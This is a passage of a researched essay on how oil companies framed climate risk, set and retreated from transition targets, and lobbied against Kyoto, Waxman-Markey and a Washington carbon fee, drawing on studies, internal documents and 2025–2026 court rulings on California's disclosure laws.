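The third frame makes consumers appear to cause the emissions. "Consumers" occurs 21 times in the advertorials and never in the internal documents. "Fossil fuel" occurs nine times in the advertorials and 144 times in the internal documents, which are only about twice as long. In 1999 Mobil told readers that "growing demand will boost CO2 emissions", without mentioning the companies that supplied the fuel. In 2007, shortly after BP had popularised the personal carbon footprint, ExxonMobil suggested that readers take "simple steps" such as improving their petrol mileage.

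Companies' statements about climate risk and energy demand support each other. ExxonMobil described the benefits of energy in concrete terms, such as lit homes and rising living standards, but left the "risks of climate change" undefined. In 2001 it wrote that "most people acknowledge" that human-caused climate change is a long-term risk. Supran and Oreskes warn that the company could later use such statements to argue that its customers knew the danger and bought the fuel anyway, as cigarette companies argued about smokers. The company could plausibly use them this way, but that does not show that anyone wrote them for that purpose.

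ExxonMobil defends its emphasis on demand in *Plaintiff Exxon Mobil Corporation's Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over California's climate disclosure laws. The company objects to treating large companies as uniquely responsible "no matter how efficiently they satisfy societal demand" for energy. Customers do burn most of the carbon an oil company sells, and Supran and Oreskes agree that demand is part of the problem. But they argue that the advertorials stressed demand so heavily that they obscured the role of supply.

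### Scientists and insurers say it too

If scientists and insurers ordinarily use the word "risk", a company that uses it may just be speaking as experts do. The study's word counts are partial evidence against this explanation. ExxonMobil's peer-reviewed papers contain "risk" 261 times in about 716,000 words, or 0.4 times per thousand words, compared with 2.9 in its advertorials. But most of those papers deal with physics and chemistry, where the word has little use. Insurers' reports or the IPCC's volumes on the effects of warming would make a fairer comparison, and the word is very common in both.

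The wording around "risk" is more informative than how often the word appears. The IPCC first states that people have warmed the planet and then discusses the resulting risks. Supran and Oreskes found no plain statement that people have warmed the planet in the advertorials or in ExxonMobil's main climate reports from 2002 to 2019. In its lawsuit, ExxonMobil says that it understands "the very real risks associated with climate change", which leaves their cause open.

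### Climate change as a risk to investors

In finance, "climate risk" usually means the harm that warming and climate policy could do to a company, not the harm a company does to the climate. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) to recommend what companies should tell investors. The task force published its recommendations in June 2017. It asked companies to describe:

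- how their boards oversee climate risks
- how those risks could affect their strategy in the short, medium and long term
- how they identify and manage the risks
- which measurements and targets they use

Companies should also test their strategies against hypothetical futures. For example, an oil company might work out what its fields would be worth if governments taxed carbon heavily. California's law later distinguished physical risks, such as storm damage to a refinery, from transition risks, such as a fall in demand for petrol.

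Disclosing climate-related risks can inform investors without committing the company to anything. In its annual filing of February 2025, ExxonMobil warned that climate policies "could negatively affect our investment returns" and reduce demand for oil and gas. A company could fully disclose the risk it faces from a policy such as a carbon tax, then manage that risk by lobbying against the tax.

ExxonMobil voluntarily publishes an annual climate report and describes its disclosures as "consistent with" the task force's recommendations, but it does not commit to following any particular one. It prefers to measure progress by carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output, and reports that the intensity of its operations has fallen by 15 per cent since 2016. Intensity is useful for comparing refineries of different sizes, but warming depends on total emissions, which can rise while intensity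 falls. If output had grown by 20 per cent over the same period, total emissions from operations would have risen by 2 per cent (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02).

### California's disclosure laws

In October 2023 California became the first US state to require large companies to make climate disclosures. One law, SB 253, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report emissions from sources they own or control (Scope 1) and from the power and heat they buy (Scope 2). From 2027 they were also to report all other emissions along their supply chains, including those from customers' use of their products (Scope 3). For an oil company, Scope 3 covers most of the carbon in the products it sells.

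The other law, SB 261, requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a climate risk report every two years, based on the TCFD's recommendations. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the appeals court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, and ExxonMobil filed its own suit in October 2025. They argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. ExxonMobil said SB 261 would require "granular conjecture about unknowable future developments". It also quoted SB 253's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to show that legislators hoped to embarrass large companies into cutting emissions.

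ExxonMobil can accept that climate change is risky and refuse to predict how it will affect a particular pipeline without contradicting itself. But the scenarios of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) show what would happen to a business if a given future arrived, so an investor can use them without knowing whether that future will arrive.

In August 2026 Judge Daniel Calabretta rejected ExxonMobil's argument that federal securities law preempts SB 261. He treated SB 261 as a disclosure law that does not direct how companies run their business, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Exxon challenge to California climate disclosure law* (2026).

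Business won much more in the Chamber's case. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that SB 261 and the Scope 3 requirement were probably unconstitutional, but let Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting go ahead, with the first reports due the next day. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that all three judges thought SB 261 would probably fail because it forced companies to make "value-laden" judgements on a "politically fraught" subject. One judge would have blocked both laws entirely.

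According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the Ninth Circuit majority compared emissions figures to product warnings for investors. So a state can probably require a company to report what it has emitted, but not to describe the climate risks it faces. The uncertainty that makes "risk" a convenient word in advertising also helped protect companies from having to be specific about their risks.

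The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court still has to decide the case. It must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If not, the whole law could fall. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission plans to withdraw its own climate disclosure requirements, so federal rules are unlikely to fill the gap.

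### Does disclosing a risk reduce production?

In principle, disclosing risk could keep some oil in the ground. Suppose an oil field would earn 9 per cent a year. A company that can raise money at 8 per cent will develop it. If disclosure alarms investors and they demand 10 per cent, the company won't. But a state-owned company that does not need those investors may develop the field instead.

It is hard to find a clear case of an oil company producing less because it disclosed a risk. The Ninth Circuit accepted studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent, but a company can cut those emissions by fixing leaks or buying cleaner power while selling as much oil as before. The evidence for risk reports is weaker. The court found that California had not shown SB 261 would reduce emissions, and said the state could regulate emissions directly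 instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

ExxonMobil argues that reporting total emissions pushes large companies to cut production. It considers this harmful because less efficient rivals would supply the missing fuel and emissions would rise. Emissions would rise only if rivals replaced nearly all of that fuel. By John Browne's 1997 figures for BP, about a tenth of the carbon came from the company's operations and the rest from customers burning its fuel. If a rival's operations emitted twice as much per unit of fuel, its fuel would cause about 10 per cent more emissions in total, so rivals would have to replace more than about 91 per cent of the lost supply for emissions to rise. They would probably replace less if the cut raised prices and people bought less fuel.

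## What does "responsible transition" messaging promise, and what did companies do?

In "responsible transition" messaging, a company accepts that the energy system must change and presents itself as the one to change it gradually. BP provided a prominent example in February 2020, when it announced that it aimed to reach net zero by 2050, meaning it would then add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removed or offset. Five years later it abandoned its plan to shrink its oil and gas business.

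"Responsible transition" messages usually combine a distant net-zero date with nearer targets and a list of technologies. Companies call natural gas a "bridge" from coal to renewable energy, and expect carbon capture and hydrogen to deal with much of the remaining pollution. They describe the change they want as "orderly", "balanced" or "responsible". Few people would object to those aims, but they don't specify how much oil a company will sell in, for example, 2035.

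### What the targets cover

Oil companies' net-zero pledges differed in which emissions they covered. Shell's pledge covered the fuel it sells, which causes more than 90 per cent of the emissions it reports. ExxonMobil's 2022 pledge covered only the sites it operates, not its products, which cause about 85 per cent of its emissions. Chevron's was similarly narrow. These figures come from *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Senate Budget committees.

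Shorter-term targets often limit carbon intensity instead of total emissions. In 2021 Shell promised to cut the carbon intensity of its energy products by 20 per cent by 2030, 45 per cent by 2035 and 100 per cent by 2050, compared with 2016. The table shows two ways a hypothetical company could reduce its carbon intensity without reducing its emissions.

| | Units of energy sold | Carbon per unit | Total carbon |
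| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10% less carbon per unit, 20% more units | 120 | 0.90 | 108 |
| Same oil and gas, plus 25 units of wind power | 125 | 0.80 | 100 |

In the second row, higher sales raise total emissions by 8 per cent. In the third, the company cuts intensity by 20 per cent while selling as much oil and gas as before. Higher targets are harder to meet this way, since a 45 per cent cut would take 82 units of wind power. A 100 per cent cut is impossible without ending total emissions, because zero carbon per unit means zero in total. An intensity target therefore allows the most freedom in the early years, when the company's current managers are still in charge.

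### Four companies from 2009 to 2020

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies said with what they did over twelve years. The researchers counted 39 keywords in annual reports, such as "climate", "transition" and "renewable", and adjusted for the length of each report. They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions. A company got +1 for a step towards clean energy, −1 for a step away from it and 0 if there was no evidence of either. They also examined the companies' spending, earnings, production, reserves and sales.

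| Company | Words in annual reports | Pledges and actions | Clean energy as a share of capital spending, 2010 to 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BP | Climate terms rose from 22 to 326 | Most pledges, and the only step-by-step plan to change its business | Over 2% |
| Shell | "Renewable" rose from 3 to 91 | Net-zero pledge without an explicit plan | 1.33% |
| Chevron | "Climate" appeared only 45 times in twelve years | Action score never above zero | About 0.2% |
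| ExxonMobil | Hard to compare, because it mostly published short summaries | Action score never above zero | About 0.2% |

Some of the companies' actions contradicted their pledges. BP said in its 2019 annual report that it would shift investment away from oil and gas, but that year it gained access to another 58,000 square kilometres for exploration. Shell promised to spend $1 billion to $2 billion a year on renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. Li and colleagues concluded that none of the four companies was moving to a clean energy business and that accusations of greenwashing were well founded.

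The low action scores carry more weight because the scoring was generous. A company could earn points for "action" by joining an industry climate group or drawing up a plan. The production figures are weaker evidence about the pledges. ExxonMobil promised least, yet it was the only company whose output fell consistently, by 17 per cent between 2011 and 2020, which Li and colleagues attributed to the market. Shell's output rose by about a quarter between 2015 and 2020, but it bought a rival, BG Group, during that time, and the purchase did not by itself increase the total supply of gas. The study also ended in the year BP adopted its plan, too soon to show whether BP would carry it out.

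### Messages about net zero and the Paris Agreement

The Democratic staff's report draws on internal documents from an investigation that Democrats on the House Oversight Committee began in 2021, when they controlled the House. They subpoenaed the four companies, the API and the US Chamber of Commerce. When the report came out in April 2024, they were in the House minority and were working with the Democratic majority on the Senate Budget Committee. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *holding big oil accountable for climate costs*, the report is based on more than 4,500 previously undisclosed documents. The staff complain that the companies withheld or heavily redacted more than 4,000 others.

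ExxonMobil dismissed the findings as "tired allegations" and an API spokesperson called them "unfounded election year rhetoric", according to Axios' *Democrats unveil Big Oil report after 3-year investigation* (2024). Neither reply disputed a particular document. But the staff chose which messages to quote and sometimes read more into them than the words support.

ExxonMobil has publicly backed the Paris Agreement since 2015. In 2019 its director of greenhouse gas policy recommended that the company press the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, an industry group, to remove references to Paris from its documents. The official worried that such language might commit members to tougher targets. Two years later the same official wrote a post on ExxonMobil's website reaffirming the company's support for the agreement. ExxonMobil evidently wanted to endorse the agreement without being measured against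 it.

BP's messages are more mixed. In June 2019 an official responsible for climate policy warned that it went "a bit too far" to imply support for net zero by 2050. The official said this goal would require government policy likely to "put some existing assets at risk", and that BP had not discussed it internally. The staff take this as proof that the official thought BP could not meet its target. But BP did not set that target until eight months later, and the email reads more like caution about announcing a policy it did not yet have.

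In another BP email, from 2017, an official wrote of the Paris Agreement that "No one is committed to anything, other than to stay in the game." The official was arguing that the United States should stay in the agreement, and each country does set its own target under it, so the remark is less cynical than it sounds. The evidence against Chevron is weaker still. The staff quote a Trump administration official who asked a Chevron employee and others to praise the US withdrawal from Paris, but they quote no reply.

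On a draft of BP's publicity, apparently from 2021, someone suggested replacing "In a crisis" with "To meet a tough challenge", because "we risk putting pressure on ourselves" by speaking of a crisis. Consultants who tested BP's message on focus groups found that people thought the company was greenwashing. The consultants advised BP to show sustained investment and report against clear benchmarks.

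### Is gas a bridge?

The case for gas as a bridge fuel starts from the fact that a gas-fired power station emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as a coal-fired one for the same electricity. A country that replaces coal with gas can therefore cut emissions quickly. But natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks from wells and pipelines before anyone burns it.

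Companies and their critics can both quote sound figures for the warming from gas by choosing different periods and leak rates. Burning a kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If 3 per cent of the gas leaks before it is burned, about 31 grams escape for every kilogram burned. Over 20 years methane traps about 84 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so the leak has the effect of another 2.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide. That nearly doubles the warming from gas and removes almost all of its advantage over coal, leaving aside the methane that escapes from coal mines. Over a century methane traps only about 30 times as much heat, so the leak adds the equivalent of 0.9 kilograms and gas keeps a clear advantage over coal.

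The Democratic staff say companies privately acknowledged significant evidence that gas was as bad as coal. The messages they quote mostly show BP employees worrying about other people's findings. A 2018 draft presentation included the heading "Gas doesn't support climate goals when you take methane emissions into account", but the heading apparently summarized 15 critical press articles. In 2019 an executive called an article about a study linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "another blow against natural gas". In 2017 someone commenting on a draft speech for BP's chief executive pointed out more directly that all the models with a continuing role for gas assumed widespread carbon capture. BP therefore knew that its case for gas depended on a technology hardly anyone was using.

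BP also wavered on rules against methane leaks. When the head of the EPA set out a legal theory in 2019 for no longer regulating methane directly, a BP executive wrote that it was "aligned with our thinking". A year later, when the agency finished the rollback, BP said it "respectfully disagree[d]". BP had adopted its net-zero aim in between, so it may have genuinely changed its mind, though its lobbyists had asked for the old rules to be reconsidered or revoked.

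In 2021 BP planned a campaign on gas, carbon capture and hydrogen whose business objective was to give gas "an enduring role over the next decades". That aim is hard to reconcile with presenting gas as a bridge fuel, which is supposed to make way for renewables.

### Carbon capture, hydrogen and algae

Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide at the industrial plant that produces it and storing it underground. Hydrogen releases no carbon dioxide when it burns, but producers make most of it from natural gas, which does release carbon dioxide. Hydrogen therefore helps the climate little unless producers capture that carbon dioxide or make the hydrogen with clean electricity.

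In a 2016 internal presentation, BP staff wrote that carbon capture had "stalled" and would need a "robust carbon price" to spread. They also noted that carbon capture "could help sustain gas demand growth for longer". ExxonMobil has said publicly that reaching net zero by 2050 would require deploying the technology at 185 times the present rate. But in 2019, while preparing an advertisement featuring children, its employees changed the ending "to not focus on how catching carbon is hard".

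The Democratic staff argue that companies with such large profits should have paid for carbon capture themselves instead of asking for subsidies. This is too harsh, because a company that captures its carbon dioxide takes on a cost that its rivals avoid when anyone may release it for free. Wanting a carbon price or a tax credit is a reasonable response. The stronger complaint is that the advertisements gave viewers the impression that a solution was already on its way.

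The algae campaign is the clearest mismatch between messaging and action. From 2009 to 2023, ExxonMobil spent about $350 million on research into fuel from algae and nearly $175 million on advertising that research. An internal document from 2018 described the technology as "decades away from the scale we need". All four companies had ended their algae programmes by 2023. The advertisements fit the delay argument that Lamb and colleagues call technological optimism, although ExxonMobil did fund real research.

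Current spending is harder to judge because there is no agreed definition of low-carbon. BP, for example, included convenience stores at petrol stations. The Democratic staff put low-carbon spending in 2023 at 4 per cent of total spending for Chevron, 6 per cent for ExxonMobil and 11 per cent for Shell. But their totals include payments to shareholders, so these percentages are lower than they would be as a proportion of investment alone.

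### BP and Shell change course

BP's 2020 plan was unusual because it included a cut in output of about 40 per cent by 2030. BP later softened this to a target of 2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, a unit that combines oil and gas by energy content. On 26 February 2025 it abandoned the planned cut altogether. BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) set a goal of 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, 15 to 25 per cent above the target it replaced. The company planned to invest about $10 billion a year in oil and gas and $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year in its "transition" businesses, the latter over $5 billion a year less than before. BP also stated that "all previous aims and targets have now been retired".

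BP's chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said the company's faith in a fast transition had been "misplaced" and that it had gone "too far, too fast" (Webb and Anchondo (2025), in *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset*). BP changed course more sharply in low-carbon energy than in oil and gas. Argus Media reported that BP had already spent $9.8 billion on oil and gas in 2024, so the new figure was only a slight increase.

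BP beat its target for cutting emissions from its own operations, which it could meet by running its sites more cleanly. It had cut these emissions by about 38 per cent since 2019, against a target of 20 per cent by 2025, and now aims for 45 to 50 per cent by 2030. But it dropped the target that meant selling less. It kept "net zero sales" as an aim, though the announcement gave no figure or date for it.

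Shell weakened its transition plans in stages. In 2021 it said its oil production would fall by 1 to 2 per cent a year until 2030, counting fields it sold to others. In June 2023 it announced that it would keep production stable. In March 2024 it loosened its 2030 target from a 20 per cent cut in carbon intensity to a cut of 15 to 20 per cent, and dropped its 2035 target. It kept its target of net zero by 2050, a date it had described as "currently outside our planning period". The American companies had promised less. In 2024 ExxonMobil planned to raise output by about 10 per cent by 2027, and Chevron also expected to grow.

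Artificial intelligence's demand for electricity has given companies a new argument for gas. In February 2025 Shell forecast that world demand for liquefied natural gas would rise by about 60 per cent by 2040, partly because of artificial intelligence, according to AFP's *BP to up oil and gas output, slash clean energy spend* (2025). Data centres need electricity at all hours, and gas-fired stations can supply it when the wind drops. However, using gas to meet new demand weakens the claim that gas lowers emissions. Replacing coal with gas roughly halves a power station's carbon dioxide emissions, but burning gas to meet new demand adds to the total unless a coal station would have met that demand instead.

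In April 2026, BP asked shareholders to release it from earlier resolutions that required climate reporting, and they refused (Ferman, 2026, *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*). Management had argued that new disclosure laws had "largely superseded" those duties (AJ Bell, *BP shareholders reject management bid to cut climate impact reporting*). Shell's board advised shareholders to vote against a resolution asking how the company would create value if demand for oil and gas fell (ESG Today, *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*). Meg O'Neill, who became BP's chief executive in April, is due to present her strategy on 15 December.

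### The companies' defence

The companies' strongest argument is that people burn oil and gas because they need to travel, cook and keep warm, and will keep doing so until they can afford something better. They also argue that if BP pumps less, a state-owned producer or a less careful private one will pump more, and that if many producers cut back before the alternatives are ready, prices will jump and the poorest will suffer most. They can point to BP, which tried to move early until its shareholders lost patience.

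ExxonMobil takes the point about replacement furthest, writing that cuts by individual companies "would have no impact on demand". Suppose a 1 per cent rise in the oil price leads other producers to raise output by *s* per cent and buyers to cut consumption by *d* per cent. When one company withdraws some oil, the price rises until extra supply and lower consumption together fill the gap. The share that rivals replace is therefore roughly:

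replaced share = s ÷ (s + d)

If *s* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2 (invented figures), rivals replace 60 of every 100 barrels and the world burns 40 fewer. ExxonMobil would be entirely right only if buyers ignored the price completely or rivals could expand without limit at today's price. Neither is realistic, but the company is right that rivals would cancel much of the benefit. Its argument applies fully when a company sells a field instead of closing it, because the buyer can keep pumping the same oil.

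Chevron adds that world emissions can fall while "the most efficient producers" expand. One company could grow in a shrinking market, but the argument works for all four only if other producers shrink by more than the four grow. Companies also try to influence demand. The API's lawsuit against federal limits on vehicle emissions was an attempt to protect demand for petrol.

The warning about price shocks has good support. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on energy, and in 2026 the war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up the oil price. But that supply was lost suddenly, whereas a decline that companies announce ten years ahead gives buyers time to adapt and governments time to help them. The warning therefore supports cutting output gradually but does little to justify raising it. The 2026 crisis also showed how exposed people are to price shocks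 while they depend on oil.

BP's experience gives some support to the claim that investors punish early movers. Its profit fell 97 per cent in 2024, and the activist investor Elliott Investment Management built a stake and pressed for change. But AFP attributes the fall in profit to higher costs and weaker oil and gas prices, which are not obviously the result of going green. BP's shares later recovered, rising nearly 60 per cent in the year to April 2026, but City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM* (2026) credits the war for much of the rise.

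Some investors also doubt the return to oil. At BP's April meeting, 25.86 per cent of votes backed a resolution asking the company to show that its new oil and gas projects would be profitable, according to ACCR's *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline*. ACCR, a shareholder advocacy group that helped file the resolution, calculates that, on average, each dollar the industry has spent on conventional exploration since 2000 has destroyed 71 cents of value.

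The arguments about replacement and investors are strongest for a company that acts alone. Voluntary pledges are vulnerable because rivals need not follow them and owners can replace the managers who made them. AI companies' safety pledges may be vulnerable in the same way. A binding limit on all producers would largely remove both problems, so a company that sincerely relies on these arguments has good reason to support one.

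## What do companies do when a costly, binding measure is proposed, and does it work?

Three proposals would have made American companies limit their carbon emissions or pay for them: the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 to cap national emissions, and a carbon fee on the ballot in Washington State in 2018. Much of the fossil fuel industry opposed all three, and none took effect in the United States. It is much harder to establish whether that opposition was the reason.

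### Kyoto and the countries it left out

In April 1995, governments meeting in Berlin agreed to finish negotiating emission limits for rich countries by the end of 1997. They exempted developing countries from new commitments in that round because they believed rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to go first.

The exemption gave American opponents an effective argument. In June 1997 the Global Climate Coalition, which had long disputed the science, ran a *New York Times* advertisement headed "Don't Risk Our Economic Future". The text reproduced in Beatie Wolfe's *Don't risk our future* describes China, India, Mexico and Brazil as competitors pressuring the United States to accept the treaty.

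The following month the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The text, U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposed signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries over the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

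The senators voted unanimously but disagreed about whether warming was a problem, as the debate in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows. Chuck Hagel of Nebraska said scientists had not come close to showing that there was a problem. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, thought people were probably warming the planet and that this justified "taking some action and taking it now". He wanted China and other large developing countries to accept binding limits from the start, but said these could be modest at first and suited to each country's level of development. Negotiators could have tried to meet Byrd's condition, but a Chinese promise would hardly have satisfied Hagel, because he doubted the problem existed.

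In September, trade associations launched the Global Climate Information Project, a $13 million advertising campaign. The scripts appear in the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*. In one, a man filling his petrol tank hears that the treaty would force the United States to cut energy use by more than 20 per cent, that it could add fifty cents to the price of a gallon, and that China, India and Mexico would be exempt. In another, a hand cuts countries out of a map of the world. Both end with the line "It's not global and it won't work."

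The sponsors named on screen included farmers' groups, a carpenters' union, the Seniors Coalition and the National Black Chamber of Commerce. The API and the Global Climate Coalition appeared only in the longer list on the campaign's website. Some newspaper advertisements revealed even less about who was in charge. ClimateFiles' *1997 Newspaper Advertisements by ClimateFacts.org, Global Climate Coalition, trade associations and unions* describes one that listed trade associations but no lead organisation. The unions had their own interests, though. The United Mine Workers, which also sponsored the campaign, represented people whose jobs depended on coal.

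Rick Claussen, who designed the advertisements, distanced them from denial. "If there's a problem then certainly everybody wants to do what they can," he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Global Warming Confusion*. But the campaign's website included claims that the sun might explain most of the warming and that satellites showed none.

The claim about exemptions was true, since 132 of 166 countries faced no new limits. The worry about China was also well founded. Hagel expected China to overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, and it did so in about 2006. The claim that "it won't work" was weaker, because the treaty could still reduce emissions in the rich countries it bound, and governments meant it as a first step. AI companies now make a similar argument about China.

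At Kyoto in December, 39 developed countries accepted a combined emissions cut of 5.2 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, including a 7 per cent cut for the United States. Negotiators dropped an article that would have let developing countries volunteer for binding limits, after China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia led opposition to it. Vice-President Al Gore said the administration would not send the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. The administration never sent it, and George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in March 2001.

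Three months later, a State Department official prepared talking points for a meeting with the coalition. One read, "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." The note is good evidence that the coalition had access to the government, but weaker evidence of its influence, because officials often flatter the groups they meet.

The Senate voted two months before the television campaign began, so the campaign could not have caused the result. The coalition's lobbyists had already been lobbying senators, though, and may have helped the resolution's sponsors gather support. In 1998 the coalition struggled to raise money for another campaign because most of its members thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway.

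The API proposed voluntary action instead of the treaty, although the Clinton administration had sought binding limits because voluntary measures had failed. In 2002 Bush announced a voluntary programme to slow the growth of emissions, not to reduce them. He had promised during his campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, but dropped the idea within two months of taking office because of the cost, as the Center for Public Integrity recounts.

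### Forecasts that left out the benefits

Many of the figures that opponents quoted came from a small group of economists. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces how the API repeatedly hired consultants, mostly from Charles River Associates, to estimate what climate policies would cost.

In 1993, the economist David Montgomery calculated that President Clinton's proposed tax on energy would destroy nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998. At a press conference, someone asked him whether the study was independent or "commissioned to meet your client's expectations", and he replied, "It was certainly the first." An industry group then spent millions of dollars threatening the election prospects of Democratic senators in swing states, and the tax failed in the Senate.

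For the Kyoto talks, Montgomery and two colleagues used a model that worked roughly as follows:

1. They projected emissions without a treaty, which grew by about 60 per cent in rich countries by 2030.
2. They set a limit, such as a return to 1990 levels by 2010.
3. They assumed that countries would close the gap mainly by using less energy, not by switching to cleaner sources.
4. They calculated how far energy prices would have to rise to make people use that much less.
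5. They converted the higher prices into lost output, jobs and trade.

The economists assumed that a carbon-free source of energy would become available if the carbon price rose far enough, but that it would cost six times as much as fossil fuel forever, or four times as much if things went well. A high price was a fair assumption for the 1990s, when solar power was expensive, but it was much less reasonable to assume it would last a century. Wind and solar have since become the cheapest new sources of electricity in much of the world.

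The model also left out the value of avoided warming and cleaner air. A policy that cost $100 billion a year and prevented $150 billion of damage would appear as a $100 billion loss. Paul Bernstein, one of the three economists, told Franta he thought the API knew that the modelling "would produce the results the API wanted". He still considers the cost estimates sound but regrets that he could not tell "the whole story". He thinks the models were suitable for comparing policies that cut emissions by the same amount. Such policies would have equal benefits, so leaving the benefits out would not affect the ranking.

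Politicians sometimes made the forecasts sound worse than they were. In the Byrd-Hagel debate, Hagel cited Charles River Associates as saying that a cap at the 1990 level would "reduce economic growth by 1 percent a year" at first and by 3 per cent later. A Mobil advertorial gave what appear to be the same results as annual losses of $105 billion in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030, or roughly 1 and 3 per cent of the economy's expected size. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year would make up a 3 per cent loss in size in about 18 months, but losing a percentage point of growth every year would leave it about 18 per cent smaller after two decades than it would otherwise have been.

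Neither Hagel nor Mobil mentioned that the API had paid for the work. The Clinton administration had promised its own analysis but abandoned it shortly before the vote, so there were few official figures to compare with the API's. The administration later published an estimate of Kyoto's cost that was about a tenth of the $100 billion a year Charles River Associates had predicted.

Franta, who has consulted on climate litigation, concludes that the consultants played "a key role" in defeating climate policy. He shows that members of Congress quoted them for two decades, often as independent experts, but he doesn't show that their figures changed anyone's vote. James Inhofe, the Oklahoma senator who cited them most often, rejected mainstream climate science and would probably have opposed the bills anyway. Others also warned about costs. A draft report commissioned by Clinton's own Energy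 Department concluded that the limits would push heavy industry abroad without reducing emissions much.

### What $700 million of lobbying did to Waxman-Markey

Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit and lets companies buy and sell them. The Waxman-Markey bill would have used this system to cut American emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 per cent below by 2050. The House passed it narrowly in June 2009. A year later, Senate Democrats were a few votes short and gave up on it.

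Opponents again relied on cost forecasts. Virginia Foxx, a Republican representative, told the House that the "independent" Charles River Associates expected the bill to reduce employment by 2.3 to 2.7 million jobs a year. Companies also left some of the opposition to their trade association, the API. In August 2009 it organised rallies against the bill, although its members BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips belonged to a business alliance that supported cap and trade.

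Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the Waxman–Markey bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, the economists Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure what this money achieved. American lobbying records show how much a company spent but not whether it stood to gain or lose from the bill, so they inferred each company's interest from its share price.

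They began with a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the United States would adopt cap and trade. The price of a bet gave a running estimate of the bill's chances. They then looked at how each company's shares moved when those chances changed:

effect of the bill on a company's value = unusual change in its share price ÷ change in the bill's chances

Suppose the bill's chances of passing rise from 40 to 50 per cent and a power company's shares fall by 0.2 per cent more than the wider market's movements would explain. Passing the bill would then cost the company about 2 per cent of its value (0.2 ÷ 0.10). The researchers estimated this effect from many days of trading because share prices also move for other reasons.

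They found that companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. They needed a game-theoretic model to estimate how that spending affected the bill's chance of passing. The model treats lobbying as a contest between companies that each pursue their own interest. A simplified example shows how spending can reveal influence. If the bill would cost a company $1 billion, the company should keep lobbying until the last dollar it spends reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. That last dollar must therefore reduce the bill's chance of passing by one in a billion. At that rate, another $1 million would reduce it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

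Meng and Rode concluded that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying overall reduced the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent. They valued this effect at $60 billion, or 13 per cent of the climate damage they expected the bill to prevent, which implies a total of about $460 billion.

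The estimate assumes that the betting market judged the bill's chances reasonably well, that no other news moved both the bets and the shares, and that companies understood their own interests and spent accordingly. Some companies, however, may lobby out of habit or to please politicians. The estimate also leaves out privately owned companies such as Koch Industries, because their shares aren't traded, and the effects of think tanks and public advertising.

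If the 13-point figure is right, lobbying raised the bill's chance of failing from 45 to 58 per cent. Given that the bill did fail, the chance that lobbying made the difference is 13 ÷ 58, or a little over one in five, assuming that lobbying never helped the bill. The figure also covers companies of every kind, so the oil industry's share of the effect could be smaller.

Other events probably mattered too. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists Senator Ted Kennedy's death, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority; Barack Obama's decision to put health care first; and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement.

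### A carbon fee in Washington State

In November 2018, Washington State voted on Initiative 1631, which proposed a fee of $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide from 2020, rising by $2 a year until the state met its climate goals. At first, the fee would have added about 13 cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. Most of the money would have gone to clean energy, public transport and similar projects.

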